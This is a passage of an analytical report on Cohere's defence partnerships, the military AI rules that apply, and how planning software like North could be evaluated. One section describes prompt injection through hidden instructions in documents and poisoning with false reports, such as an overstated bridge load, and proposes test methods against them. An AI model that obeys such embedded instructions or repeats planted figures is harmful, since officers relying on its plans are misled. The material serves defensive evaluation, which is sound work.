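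Human staffs have the same effect on commanders. They too prepare a few courses of action and recommend one, often under pressure and with their own blind spots. But a commander who has worked with the same major for a year knows her tendencies, such as being too bold, and can ask her what she left out. A commander can also learn a program's tendencies, but only through long practice and only if nobody replaces the model.

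A headquarters could reduce the problem by having the system list options in no particular order, identify what information would change its assessment, and prepare plans for likely events in advance. The commander could also form a view before looking at the list. These measures take time or are inconvenient, and a hurried staff may drop them.

### Which rules would apply

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds Canada and Spain whatever software they use. A commander who orders an unlawful attack can't excuse it by saying that software recommended it. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires both countries to check whether new weapons and methods of warfare are legal. A program that summarises reports is probably neither a weapon nor a method of warfare. It is less clear whether a program that recommends attacks would count as one.

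The rules written specifically for AI are mostly weaker. Under Canada's strategy, its forces are to use AI to "augment, not replace" human action and decisions. Low-risk uses may have little human involvement, but a human must always be in the loop when lethal force is involved. A mission plan could fall anywhere between these two cases, and the strategy does not specify how much human involvement it would need.

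The Department of National Defence's *Line of Effort 3*, the part of the strategy on ethics and safety, also requires staff to justify and document any decision to use AI in tasks that depend on human judgement. They must be able to trace and explain the resulting decisions. The department promised a risk framework to put these requirements into practice. The strategy directs the department's work but is not a law, and a soldier or civilian would probably struggle to sue over a breach of it. The strategy also states that some defence uses may fall outside the federal government's general policy on AI, and leaves the heads of the department's branches to fill the gaps.

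Spain's defence ministry adopted its own strategy in 2023 through Resolution 11197/2023. As Spain's *La inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar* (2025), a statement to the United Nations, sets out, it has seven principles:

- legality
- human responsibility and accountability
- intelligibility and traceability
- reliability and transparency
- governability, which includes a way to switch the system off
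- mitigation of bias
- privacy

The statement also says that Spain will not delegate the final decision to machines, and that it will test every AI system under heavy load and in an environment different from the one in which it was trained. Such testing would be a useful requirement for IndraMind, since a system that works well on tidy exercise data may fail on real messages. The ministry was still writing its detailed rules in April 2025. A ministerial resolution can bind the ministry's staff, but it binds a supplier like Cohere only if the ministry writes the requirements into a contract.

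Six of the seven principles correspond to those in NATO's 2021 AI strategy, which the alliance revised in 2024. Spain added the seventh, privacy. NATO's principles are a political commitment by its members, and no court enforces them. But Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, Spain's chief of defence staff, writes in Revista Española de Defensa's *Inteligencia artificial al servicio de la paz* (2026) that they are requirements for any system that uses AI within the alliance. He also calls a human in the loop a legal and moral necessity. An officer under his command would be unwise to treat the principles as optional. Canada's strategy is more cautious and mentions the NATO principles as a standard to develop further with allies.

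López Calderón was speaking at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which Spain hosted in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its final document, *Pathways to Action*, comes closest to covering the uses that Indra and Calian describe. REAIM (2026) states that decision support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The right degree of human involvement depends, among other things, on the situation, the task, and the training and fatigue of the people involved. The same software may thus need different safeguards when an officer is exhausted and has ten minutes than when the officer is rested and has an hour.

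The document also asks states to train people on a system before they use it in operations, to limit each system to the uses they have tested it for, and to keep audit trails. In the Latvian bridge case, an audit trail would help investigators only if it recorded the reports the system left out as well as those it used.

*Pathways to Action* is not binding. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed it there. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 countries, including Canada and Spain. China and the United States are not on it, though the United States had endorsed the document from an earlier summit. Eight of NATO's 32 members are also not on the list, including Latvia, where the Canadian-led brigade is based. Officers from different countries in an allied headquarters there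 could be using the same software under different commitments.

Even a willing ministry may find the record-keeping hard. Britain is one of the 45 endorsers, but its defence ministry leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates, as Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. If an AI summary passes through three documents without a label, the officer who relies on it can't know that it needs checking.

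The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, but it could still apply to a civil version of IndraMind, such as one used in an emergency control room. That version might then face stricter legal duties than the military one built on the same software.

### Cohere's usage policy

Cohere's *Usage Policy*, last updated in November 2024, does not mention military use. It bans activities related to the production, sale, trafficking or marketing of weapons. Read literally, that could stop a shipbuilder from using North to write a bid for an armed submarine. Cohere has agreements with several arms manufacturers, so it must either read the clause narrowly or give them different terms.

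A ban on "High Risk Activities" is more relevant to Indra and Calian. It covers cases where the software's use or failure could reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or severe damage. Ranking courses of action in a real battle would seem to fall under it. However, the policy exempts "backoffice uses", such as summarising documents. The summary about the bridge might therefore be allowed, even though an error in it could kill a tank crew. Cohere bases the exemption on the type of task, although the danger depends on how people use the result.

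The same clause bans automated decisions about individuals in areas such as education and employment, which could affect Calian's training work. North could summarise a trainee's exercise results for an instructor, but under the public policy it could not decide by itself who passes.

Cohere can suspend customers who break the policy, but would struggle to do so on an air-gapped network. The open licence for Command A+ does not exclude military use, and a negotiated contract could set stricter or looser terms than the public policy.

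A more explicit policy wouldn't settle the matter either. A 2025 version of Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* listed "military and warfare" among activities with a high risk of physical harm, even though Mistral had announced a partnership with the German defence company Helsing in February of that year.

### How autonomous IndraMind is meant to be

Indra makes much bolder claims about IndraMind than about Cohere. At the launch in October 2025, Ignacio Martínez called IndraMind a digital brain that enables systems to "think, decide, and anticipate", and said it could operate autonomously in real time. Indra Group also described operations "with a high degree of autonomy" and drones acting together. These descriptions belong at the independent end of the scale.

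In another announcement, Indra Group says IndraMind can improve command and control, help armoured vehicles identify threats, and automate operations on platforms including anti-drone defences. The company promises decisions at a speed no opponent can match. It says it controls how its algorithms are developed so that they comply with regulations and remain traceable, but it doesn't explain who may overrule them or how.

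Some of this is sales talk, and the case for automation is stronger in drone defence than in planning. A person may have only seconds to react to an approaching drone, while a brigade plan usually allows hours. But IndraMind could connect the two. When Cohere's model summarises reports for an officer, the officer has a chance to catch a mistake before it does harm. That check is lost if another part of IndraMind uses the same summary to send a drone to look at a location without anyone's approval. Cohere and Indra expect to integrate the model into IndraMind under their memorandum, so the Spanish forces would need to know which other components can read its output.

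### Better-informed staff or weaker judgement

The argument for such tools starts from the fact that staffs already receive more information than they can read. According to the Canadian strategy, data from modern sensors has overwhelmed human analysts. López Calderón says that people are the hardest resource for armed forces to obtain. If a headquarters receives 600 reports a day and each takes two minutes to read, one officer would need 20 hours to read them all. In a 12-hour shift, the officer would read 360 and leave 240. The fair comparison for an AI summary is therefore a tired officer's guess about which reports to skip, not a careful reading of every report.

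Better information may also protect civilians. Canada's submission to the UN lists reducing civilian casualties among the possible uses of military AI, along with predicting floods and displacement. For example, a planner who finds the one report that mentions a newly opened refugee shelter can route a convoy around the shelter.

Critics reply that the tools change what officers notice and consider. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic warn in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, part of the Australian Army's collection, that AI may alter the "choice architecture" of military decisions, meaning how options reach the person choosing. They ask whether human operators can remain more than "morally inert actioning devices". Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, points to fabricated outputs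 and opaque reasoning, which are harder for officers to catch under stress and time pressure.

Martínez Morán and his co-authors describe the risk as blind trust in the dashboard. If the AI reports that the enemy is outflanking the force, the commander has to work out whether someone has fed it false data. They also warn that officers who distrust a good tool lose its benefits. In its submission, Canada names over-reliance as a problem that future UN resolutions should address. Experimenters have measured over-reliance on other kinds of automated advice.

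The sharpest public dispute is about targeting, which neither agreement mentions. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI could pick targets faster than people could verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The same concern applies to planning, but more people usually handle a bad plan before anyone fires.

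The case for using AI to find and summarise information is stronger than the case against it, as long as officers can open the sources and have time to do so. The critics are more convincing about using AI to rank options on a short deadline, because the commander can then check the least and the order of the options matters most.

How long a commander has to think also depends on what the headquarters does with the time AI saves. Suppose a staff has 90 minutes and needs 60 to prepare its options, which leaves the commander 30. If AI cuts the preparation to 15 minutes, the commander has 75. But if the army then demands a decision within 25 minutes, the commander has only 10, less than without AI. Calian lists faster decision-making among its aims, and Ferris promises greater "tempo". An army at war may have to decide faster, because an enemy with similar tools will also be doing so. In an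 exercise, it could give the commander the extra 45 minutes instead.

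## What an evaluation would have to show

Calian and Cohere have mainly promised to evaluate North, but by early December 2026 neither had published a method, a measure of success or a result. They could build on existing work. The US Air Force has spent more than a year comparing software-generated plans with those of human staff, and other researchers have studied how people respond to a machine's advice.

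### Five ways to test the software

A company could say it had evaluated North after anything from an afternoon's demonstration to a year-long trial with a brigade. The table separates five activities that people often treat as the same.

| Type | How it works | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demonstration** | The supplier runs the software on examples it has chosen | The software can do the task at least once | How often it fails |
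| **Benchmark** | A model answers a fixed set of questions, and people or other models mark the answers | It beats certain other models on those questions | Whether officers work better with it |
| **Controlled trial with users** | Comparable staffs do the same tasks with and without the software | The software caused the difference | Whether the difference would survive real conditions |
| **Field trial** | A unit uses the software in its normal work or in a large exercise | People will use it, and it copes with real data and networks | Whether the software or something else caused any change |
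| **Security accreditation** | An official reviews the system's security and accepts the remaining risk | The army may run it on a particular network | Whether its answers are any good |

Benchmarks are the cheapest of these to repeat, and several military ones appeared in 2026. *MA-Bench* (2026) measures operational planning, which is close to the mission planning that Calian wants to improve. Marking is difficult because a planning task has no single correct answer and experts' time is expensive, so researchers often use language models to mark the plans.

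*WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of military decision-making, compared such AI markers with human experts on questions about the law of armed conflict. When the markers followed a checklist written by military lawyers, they agreed with the experts 88.9 per cent of the time on average, but without it they were much less reliable. The comparison used only 27 cases, so a marker with that score could have a true agreement rate between about 70 and 96 per cent.

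For *SALUTE* (2026), a defence benchmark, two people with defence experience marked answers to 100 randomly chosen questions. Their scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with an AI marker's, so the people and the AI mostly ranked the answers in the same order, but they could still have missed the same mistakes. None of the three models in that check came from Cohere.

A benchmark could help Calian decide whether to try North or a rival product, but only a trial with users can show whether officers plan better with the product. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) also separates testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria. Somebody outside the test organisation usually decides whether to put a system into service. Calian and Cohere can therefore test and evaluate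 North, but an army has to decide whether to use it.

The companies would need to set their criteria before the evaluation started, because if they waited for the results, they could choose whichever measure made North look best. For example, they might agree that North passes if it halves planning time without increasing the number of serious errors.

### Measuring speed, training and readiness

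Calian hopes for faster decisions, better training outcomes and stronger readiness. Evaluators would have to define each aim as a quantity that two people could measure and agree on.

| Aim | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| **Faster decisions** | Minutes from receiving a task to having a plan that passes review | The same task without North |
| **Better decisions** | Serious errors per plan, found by independent reviewers | Plans that staff wrote without North |
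| **Better training** | Performance several weeks later with North switched off | Trainees who never used North |
| **Reliable reports** | False statements and important omissions per report | Reports by staff officers on the same material |
| **Protected information** | Restricted facts that reach a user without permission | A limit set beforehand |
| **Readiness** | Hours until a headquarters issues workable orders in an unannounced exercise | Similar headquarters without North |

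An evaluation of speed should time each plan until a reviewer accepts it, so that the result includes any time an officer spends correcting the software's draft. The reviewers shouldn't know which plans involved North. LLMs tend to have a recognisable style, so a clerk might need to copy every plan into the same template before the review.

An evaluation of training would have to test trainees without the software, because a tool can improve their work while they learn less. A logistics officer who always uses North to calculate a convoy's fuel may get good marks all year, then struggle when a power failure shuts down the server. Calian could have two groups plan a convoy unaided at the start of a course and again a month after it ends, with only one group using North between the two tests.

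The US military has planned an event where such a comparison would be possible. Harper (2026) reported in October, in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, that selected Marines and other service members were to play wargames against an AI-controlled opponent and would get an LLM tool for reviewing their games afterwards. To find out whether the tool teaches them anything, the organisers would have to give it to only some players and then have everyone play again without it.

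Small error rates matter more in long reports. If each sentence has a 2 per cent chance of being false, a 20-sentence summary has a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one false sentence (1 − 0.98²⁰). Reviewers need to read the source documents to notice what the summary has left out.

To test for leaks, Calian could put an invented code word in a restricted report and then ask North about the subject from accounts without access to the report. If the word never appeared in 3,000 varied attempts, Calian could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such questions would leak it. Calian should also count how often North withholds something the user is allowed to see, because software that refuses every request would pass the leak test.

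Readiness is the hardest aim to test because it depends on people, equipment, supplies and practice. A few weeks with new software would probably change it too little to detect. Calian would do better to claim an improvement in one task, such as writing orders, than in readiness as a whole.

### The US Air Force's planning experiments

The closest experiments to what Calian describes are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams build planning tools in about two weeks, and battle managers, the officers and airmen who direct air operations, try them in simulated combat. Canadians took part in the third experiment, DASH-3, in Las Vegas in September 2025, so at least a few people in Canada's forces have seen such a comparison firsthand.

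DASH-3 produced the most impressive figures. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met the same standard. The problems included moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a Navy ship that was drifting without power.

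Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The Air Force had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone got about 20 pages of unfamiliar material to read beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it when planning.

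The company behind the best tool had also reorganised all the data in advance, including the spreadsheets and written descriptions. The tool's 97 per cent therefore reflects both the software and that preparation. Calian's archive of exercise reports would need similar work, and a trial should count the hours it takes as part of the cost.

The comparison also favours the software because it compares the best of seven teams' tools with typical human performance. A fairer test would pick the best tool on one set of problems and then measure it on another. It would also report how many plans reviewers judged, which neither account of DASH-3 does. The tools handled only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out, and Ohlund said none was ready for operational use.

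Still, the gap between 97 and 48 per cent is wide, and these flaws are unlikely to explain all of it. DASH-3 is good evidence that software can help people who have to absorb a lot of new information quickly. It is much less certain that software would help an experienced staff with a familiar problem.

The previous experiment, DASH-2, shows that speed can be misleading. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. The software therefore produced about 400 times as many plans per minute. But some of its plans wouldn't have worked, for subtle reasons such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the human staff took to write three.

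Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* reported that the software was about as accurate as people. It also reported that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, though a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, a list of 300 options would contain 90 invalid ones, and a commander would not have time to find them.

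The order of the trials can also affect the results. In the first DASH, according to ExecutiveGov, battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software. They may have done better the second time partly because they had practised. Calian could avoid this by having half the staffs use North first and the other half second.

In May 2026 the Air Force moved on to chaining programs from different companies. One identified what was happening, another matched it with available forces, and a third proposed courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), one officer said his team could now complete five or six taskings in the 50 to 60 minutes that one used to take, but Ohlund was still waiting for the full analysis. Errors can also build up along a chain. If each of three programs is right 90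 per cent of the time and can't correct the one before it, the chain is right only about 73 per cent of the time.

Another experiment followed in July. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that recorded how teams worked with and without the companies' tools, but gives no accuracy figures. The published accounts of these experiments don't name the companies, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the companies used a Cohere model.

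### Too much trust and too little

Good advice helps only if officers can tell it from bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to rely on it too little. Either can kill people. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting, under extreme stress, their combat system's correct identification of the aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives this example and reports tests of future army officers for both tendencies.

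In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had reportedly undergone extensive testing. No real AI took part, so the experiment doesn't measure how good any model is, including Cohere's.

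For comparison, the researchers used 702 members of the public of similar age and education. These came from an earlier survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). That survey found a slight aversion to algorithms among people with the least experience of AI. People who knew a little were more likely to trust AI too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

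The cadets changed their answer after 14 per cent of recommendations and the public after 23 per cent. These raw figures combine good and bad advice, and the cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the public, who did barely better than chance and so had good reason to take advice. After accounting for individual differences, Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, though they don't claim to have proved that military training was the cause.

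People who may use such systems did fairly well, which is encouraging for Calian. But looking at an aircraft for ten seconds, as a cadet did, is very different from reading a two-page plan at three in the morning, as a major might. Checking a plan takes effort, and that can affect how well people do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

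Better software can make the problem worse. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose North makes a serious mistake in 10 per cent of plans and officers catch 60 per cent of those mistakes, so 4 per cent of plans go out with one. If an update halves North's mistakes but officers check less carefully and catch only 30 per cent of them, 3.5 per cent of plans still go out with a serious mistake, barely fewer than before.

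Calian could measure this directly by putting known mistakes into some of the recommendations during an exercise, then counting how many the officers caught and how many sound recommendations they rejected. The trial would also need a group that planned without software, and reviewers should score North's recommendations before officers changed them. Ferris told the US Senate that people and machines working together consistently do better than either alone. Calian could test whether that holds for North by comparing plans from officers alone, North alone, and the two together.

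### Language models in simulated crises

Planning software could also be consistently biased toward force, and a count of its errors wouldn't reveal that. Researchers look for this bias by having LLMs play governments or commanders in a fictional crisis. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes recent work in which leading models responded to simulated opponents and assessed the risk of escalation.

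The best-known results are from 2024. Rivera and colleagues let five LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta run eight fictional countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared LLMs with national security experts in a wargame and found that they broadly agreed but differed clearly on particular choices. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) also warns of escalation but describes LLMs as useful in simulations if people supervise them.

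These results are weak evidence about Command A+, since developers have replaced the models tested and none of the five in Rivera's study came from Cohere. A model can also behave differently when the scenario resembles a game or when most of the available actions are military. The results may not apply to lower-level planning either, because a brigade planning a river crossing has fewer ways to start a nuclear war than a head of government does.

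The method is still useful. Calian could give the same 50 scenarios to North and to several experienced staffs, and compare how often each ranks an attack first. If North did so in 35 scenarios and the staffs in about 20, officers should know that before they rely on North's rankings. Human umpires would have to judge whether the attacks were wise. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes using wargame umpires' practices to make AI marking more dependable.

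### How many plans a trial needs

Suppose 20 per cent of the plans that staffs write without North contain a serious flaw, and Calian hopes North will cut this to 10 per cent. Calian can estimate how many plans it needs in each group, n, from the two rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent level, meaning that a trial of useless software would wrongly find a difference only one time in 20. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, meaning that the trial would detect a real improvement of this size four times in five. With the two rates filled in:

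n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01 = 196

Calian would therefore need about 196 plans written with North and 196 without. If each took 19 minutes, the typical time for people in DASH-3, writing all 392 would take about 124 hours, though a staff can need days to write a single full brigade plan.

A pilot with 20 plans in each group would be easier to arrange but too small to settle the question. If North halved the true rate of flawed plans, the pilot would find on average four without North and two with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. It would have only about a 14 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, and in about a quarter of such pilots the group with North would have at least as many flawed plans as the other group. Twenty flawless plans wouldn't prove much either, since software that fails 14 per cent of the time would produce 20 in a row about once in 20 attempts.

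Calian would probably need more than 196 plans per group, because plans from the same staff resemble one another. If each staff writes ten plans and the correlation between them is 0.1, the sample has to be 1.9 times as large (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 372 plans per group from 38 staffs. The two groups would need 76 staffs in total, which few armies could spare for a software trial.

A gain in speed is much easier to establish than a gain in quality. If planning times typically vary by six minutes around the average and North saves six minutes, about 16 plans per group are enough to detect the difference. A pilot can produce a firm result on speed and a vague one on quality, and a company would naturally put the firm result in its press release.

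Calian might try to show only that North saves time without making plans worse, but that would take even more data. To rule out a rise in flawed plans from 20 to 25 per cent, with the same power and a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, it would need about 790 plans per group. If North produced a gap as wide as the one in DASH-3, however, around ten plans per group could be enough to detect it.

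Calian has more practical options than a huge trial. It could have each staff plan with and without North, which cancels out some of the differences between staffs. Reviewers could count all the errors in a plan instead of only marking it flawed or sound, which provides more information per plan. Calian could also test a narrower job, such as finding every radio failure in a set of logs, where testing hundreds of questions takes days instead of years.

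The cases also have to differ in how serious a mistake would be. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes two transfers of units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other takes away the unit that screens the main force an hour before that force attacks. A tester who treated both as routine and checked only the first would miss the mistake that could lose the battle.

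### Hidden instructions and false documents

An average score on ordinary plans is weak evidence of how the software behaves when somebody is trying to deceive it. Prompt injection, in which a document contains hidden instructions to the AI, needs its own test. According to Richard and colleagues, a language model can take retrieved text as both information and a command. A filter that checks only a file's format therefore can't establish that the file is safe.

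Calian could add harmless instructions to copies of exercise reports, such as a request to end every summary with a particular word, and count how often North follows them. The test should cover actions as well as text, because an agent that can send messages or change records could do more damage than one that only writes summaries. Calian should also count how many harmless documents the filters block, because military orders are full of instructions and North would be of little use if the filters mistook them for attacks.

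Document poisoning is simpler and may be harder to stop. An attacker puts a false document where the search will find it, without giving the AI any instructions. If someone adds a report that a bridge carries 80 tonnes when it carries 40, North may repeat the false figure and correctly cite the report. To test this, Calian could plant one false report among three true ones and see whether North repeats the false figure, gives the true one or points out the conflict. Since North can't inspect the bridge, pointing out the conflict is usually the best answer.

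The testers should know how North's defences work and have time to adapt to them, as a real attacker would. They should also repeat each attempt, because an LLM may resist an instruction nine times and follow it the tenth. Even then, a good result would show only that North withstood the attacks the testers thought of.

Agents also change after the test. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with a memory changes from week to week, even if nobody updates it. A false figure that North stored in March could affect a plan in June, even after someone had deleted the source document. Calian would have to test North both with an empty memory and after weeks of use, or switch the memory off.

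Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 published test practices, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and concluded that these can't support broad claims about how agents will behave in service. They relied on documents and about a dozen interviews and ran no experiments. Classified programmes may have better methods. They think testers can still support narrower claims. "North is safe for mission planning" is too broad to test, but Calian could realistically test whether a particular version of North, with its memory off and access to one archive, finds at least 95 per cent of the relevant reports.

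### Permission to run on a military network

Before North can work with classified information, an official has to accept the security risk. Assessors typically look at who can log in, how the system separates users, what it records, how staff install fixes and which weaknesses remain. The official then approves the system for a particular network and purpose, often with conditions. The Pentagon calls this approval an Authority to Operate, and Canadian departments call their version security assessment and authorization.

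Ferris had an interest in describing the American process as slow when he said that it sometimes took 12 to 18 months, because he was asking Congress to make it easier for companies like Cohere to sell to the Pentagon. But the Air Force ran DASH-3 on unclassified imitations of its networks and data partly because certifying new software for the real ones might have taken months, according to Breaking Defense. Ferris also acknowledged that some American programmes had begun to use continuous authorisation, in which assessors keep checking a system as it changes instead of starting again each time.

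If Calian had applied on the day it announced the agreement and waited as long as Ferris described, it would get permission between late May and late November 2027. Canada's process may be quicker or slower. It is therefore unsurprising that there was no news of classified work by December 2026, although Calian could have tried North on unclassified training material by then.

Accreditation is separate from a trial of usefulness, and North could pass one and fail the other. It might protect every file correctly but produce poor plans. Officers might also love it in an unclassified trial but never get permission to connect it to the network where they do their real planning. Calian could save time by involving the assessors while it designs the trial, so that they can use the trial's results on leaks and prompt injection.

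Command A+ came out 14 months after Command A, so an approval that takes more than a year could arrive just as the next model does. The army would then have to choose between the older, approved model and a better one it had not yet assessed. It could shorten the second assessment by approving the platform separately and running the same fixed set of tests on each new model.

Richard and colleagues suggest deciding in advance when test results expire and who is responsible for renewing them. For North, the results could expire whenever Cohere supplies a new model, someone connects another database, or the agent gains permission to do something it could previously only suggest.

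## From agreement to military contract

Even if North passed its trials and security checks, an armed force would still have to order it. Cohere has mostly approached armed forces through contractors that already supply them or hope to. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it made agreements with six of these contractors: Thales, TKMS, Hanwha, Saab, Indra and Calian. By early December 2026, only the agreement with Thales had led to a military order that the companies announced.

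### How Canada's benefits policy works

Thales, TKMS, Hanwha and Saab are foreign groups that sell to Canada's armed forces or want to. Canada's Industrial and Technological Benefits (ITB) policy gives them a financial reason to find Canadian partners. A company that wins a defence contract covered by the policy must do business in Canada worth as much as the contract, according to BetaKit's *Cohere announces partnership with Thales Canada amid defence tech push*. It can do some of this through the contract itself, for example by making parts in Canada, and the rest through other purchases and investments. Bidders also describe the Canadian work they plan, and the government scores those plans along with price and technical quality. A Canadian partner can therefore help a company win a contract and then meet its ITB obligation.

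The table shows one way a foreign company could meet its obligation after winning a C$500 million contract to maintain Canadian ships. The amounts are invented, but the tenfold credit for training Indigenous workers is one of the policy changes the government announced in May 2026.

| What the company does | Credit it earns | What it still owes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wins the contract** | None | C$500 million |
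| **Repairs the ships in Canada** | C$380 million | C$120 million |
| **Buys parts from a factory in Ontario** | C$95 million | C$25 million |
| **Buys C$5 million of software from Cohere** | C$5 million | C$20 million |
| **Spends C$2 million on training Indigenous workers** | C$20 million | Nothing |

This is simplified, because the government must approve each transaction and counts only its Canadian content. The software covers 1 per cent of the obligation. The training earns four times as much credit for less than half the money, so a company that only wanted credit would have better options than buying AI.

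The policy matters more if the company needs AI software anyway. Suppose an American product costs C$4 million and Cohere's costs C$5 million. By paying C$1 million more, the company earns C$5 million in credit. It might then choose Cohere's product even if it was only as good as the American one, or slightly worse.

The Government of Canada's *Canada is strengthening defence, sovereignty, and industrial capacity through investments and partnerships* (2026) sets out the May changes. The policy will apply to purchases of C$25 million or more. Contractors will get credit up front for investing in a Canadian company's growth, and more credit for working directly with small and medium-sized businesses. Companies that outgrow the limit of 250 full-time staff will still count towards the small-business credits for another five years. Cohere had about 450 employees in December 2025, so it might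 benefit, though the merger with Aleph Alpha would more than double its size.

The policy is part of a wider effort to spend defence money at home. At CANSEC, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, summed up the defence industrial strategy as "build, partner, buy". The government wants to buy from Canadian firms where they can meet its needs, and otherwise to work with allies that will invest in Canada and share their intellectual property. Buying abroad without such a partnership is its last choice.

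Carney announced a Defence Investment Agency in October 2025 to bring procurement experts together and speed up decisions (Government of Canada, 2026). The agency runs the purchases of submarines and surveillance aircraft, which the government classes as partnerships with allies. A foreign bidder therefore has to convince Ottawa that it will bring work and technology to Canada. Cohere is probably the country's best-known developer of language models, and signing a memorandum with it requires very little from a bidder. Hemmadi wrote that by May 2026 Cohere had become "an AI of choice" for firms trying to sell to the Canadian forces.

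### The submarine and aircraft bids

The table shows what had become of Cohere's six agreements by early December 2026.

| Partner | Form and date | Programme | Intended buyer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thales Canada** | Partnership agreement, December 2025 | Maintenance and support of naval ships | Royal Canadian Navy | Thales received a task order, announced in October 2026 |
| **TKMS** | Teaming agreement, January 2026 | Canadian Patrol Submarine Project | Royal Canadian Navy | TKMS became preferred supplier in July; contract due by the end of 2027 |
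| **Hanwha** | MOU, January 2026 | Canadian Patrol Submarine Project | Royal Canadian Navy | Hanwha lost to TKMS but remains the reserve supplier |
| **Saab** | MOU, March 2026 | GlobalEye surveillance aircraft | Royal Canadian Air Force and other GlobalEye users | Saab became preferred supplier in May; non-binding terms in September |
| **Indra** | MOU, May 2026 | IndraMind | None named | No military order announced |
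| **Calian** | Collaboration agreement, May 2026 | None named | Canadian and allied forces, no unit named | No military order announced |

Canada plans to buy up to 12 submarines. It gave the two remaining bidders, Germany's TKMS and South Korea's Hanwha, instructions for their proposals in November 2025 and received the proposals in March 2026. Both companies signed agreements with Cohere between those dates.

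TKMS and Cohere signed a teaming agreement, which companies commonly use to bid for a contract together and to share the work if they win. According to ASDNews' *TKMS and Cohere Sign Teaming Agreement to Advance AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026), they would explore AI for decision support, training and managing information on board. They planned only research, prototypes and evaluation, but Ferris said that Cohere and TKMS were already "embedding critical solutions" for sailors, much as he later promised "real-world use" with Calian.

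Two weeks later, Cohere signed a memorandum with Hanwha Ocean and Hanwha Systems to explore AI for submarines and shipyards. Hanwha (2026) announced memoranda with four other Canadian companies at the same time. It called the one with Algoma Steel binding and put its potential value at up to US$250 million, but it did not call Cohere's binding or give a sum, which suggests a less firm commitment to Cohere.

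Canada chose TKMS as its preferred supplier on 6 July and expects the first four submarines in 2034. If the negotiations fail, it can turn to Hanwha, according to Vanguard's *Seaspan and other Canadian partners move to the front* (2026). Cohere had signed with both bidders, so it was sure to have a link to the winner, but it has no guaranteed place on the submarines. TKMS and the government have not yet agreed how to divide the work. CAE, a Canadian simulator maker with a much more obvious role in training crews, was also waiting to learn its share. Oliver Burkhard, the head of TKMS, said in CFJC Today's *Real work ‘begins now,’ says TKMS CEO* (2026) that finishing the negotiations by the end of 2026 would be "outstanding".

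The Swedish company Saab signed its memorandum with Cohere while trying to sell Canada the GlobalEye, a radar aircraft that detects objects in the air, at sea and on land. Saab said the agreement was "directly connected" to that potential sale, according to BetaKit's *Cohere teams up with Swedish defence firm Saab on AI*. The companies wanted to explore AI for mission support, maintenance and information processing, and had already chosen some pilot projects, which Saab did not describe.

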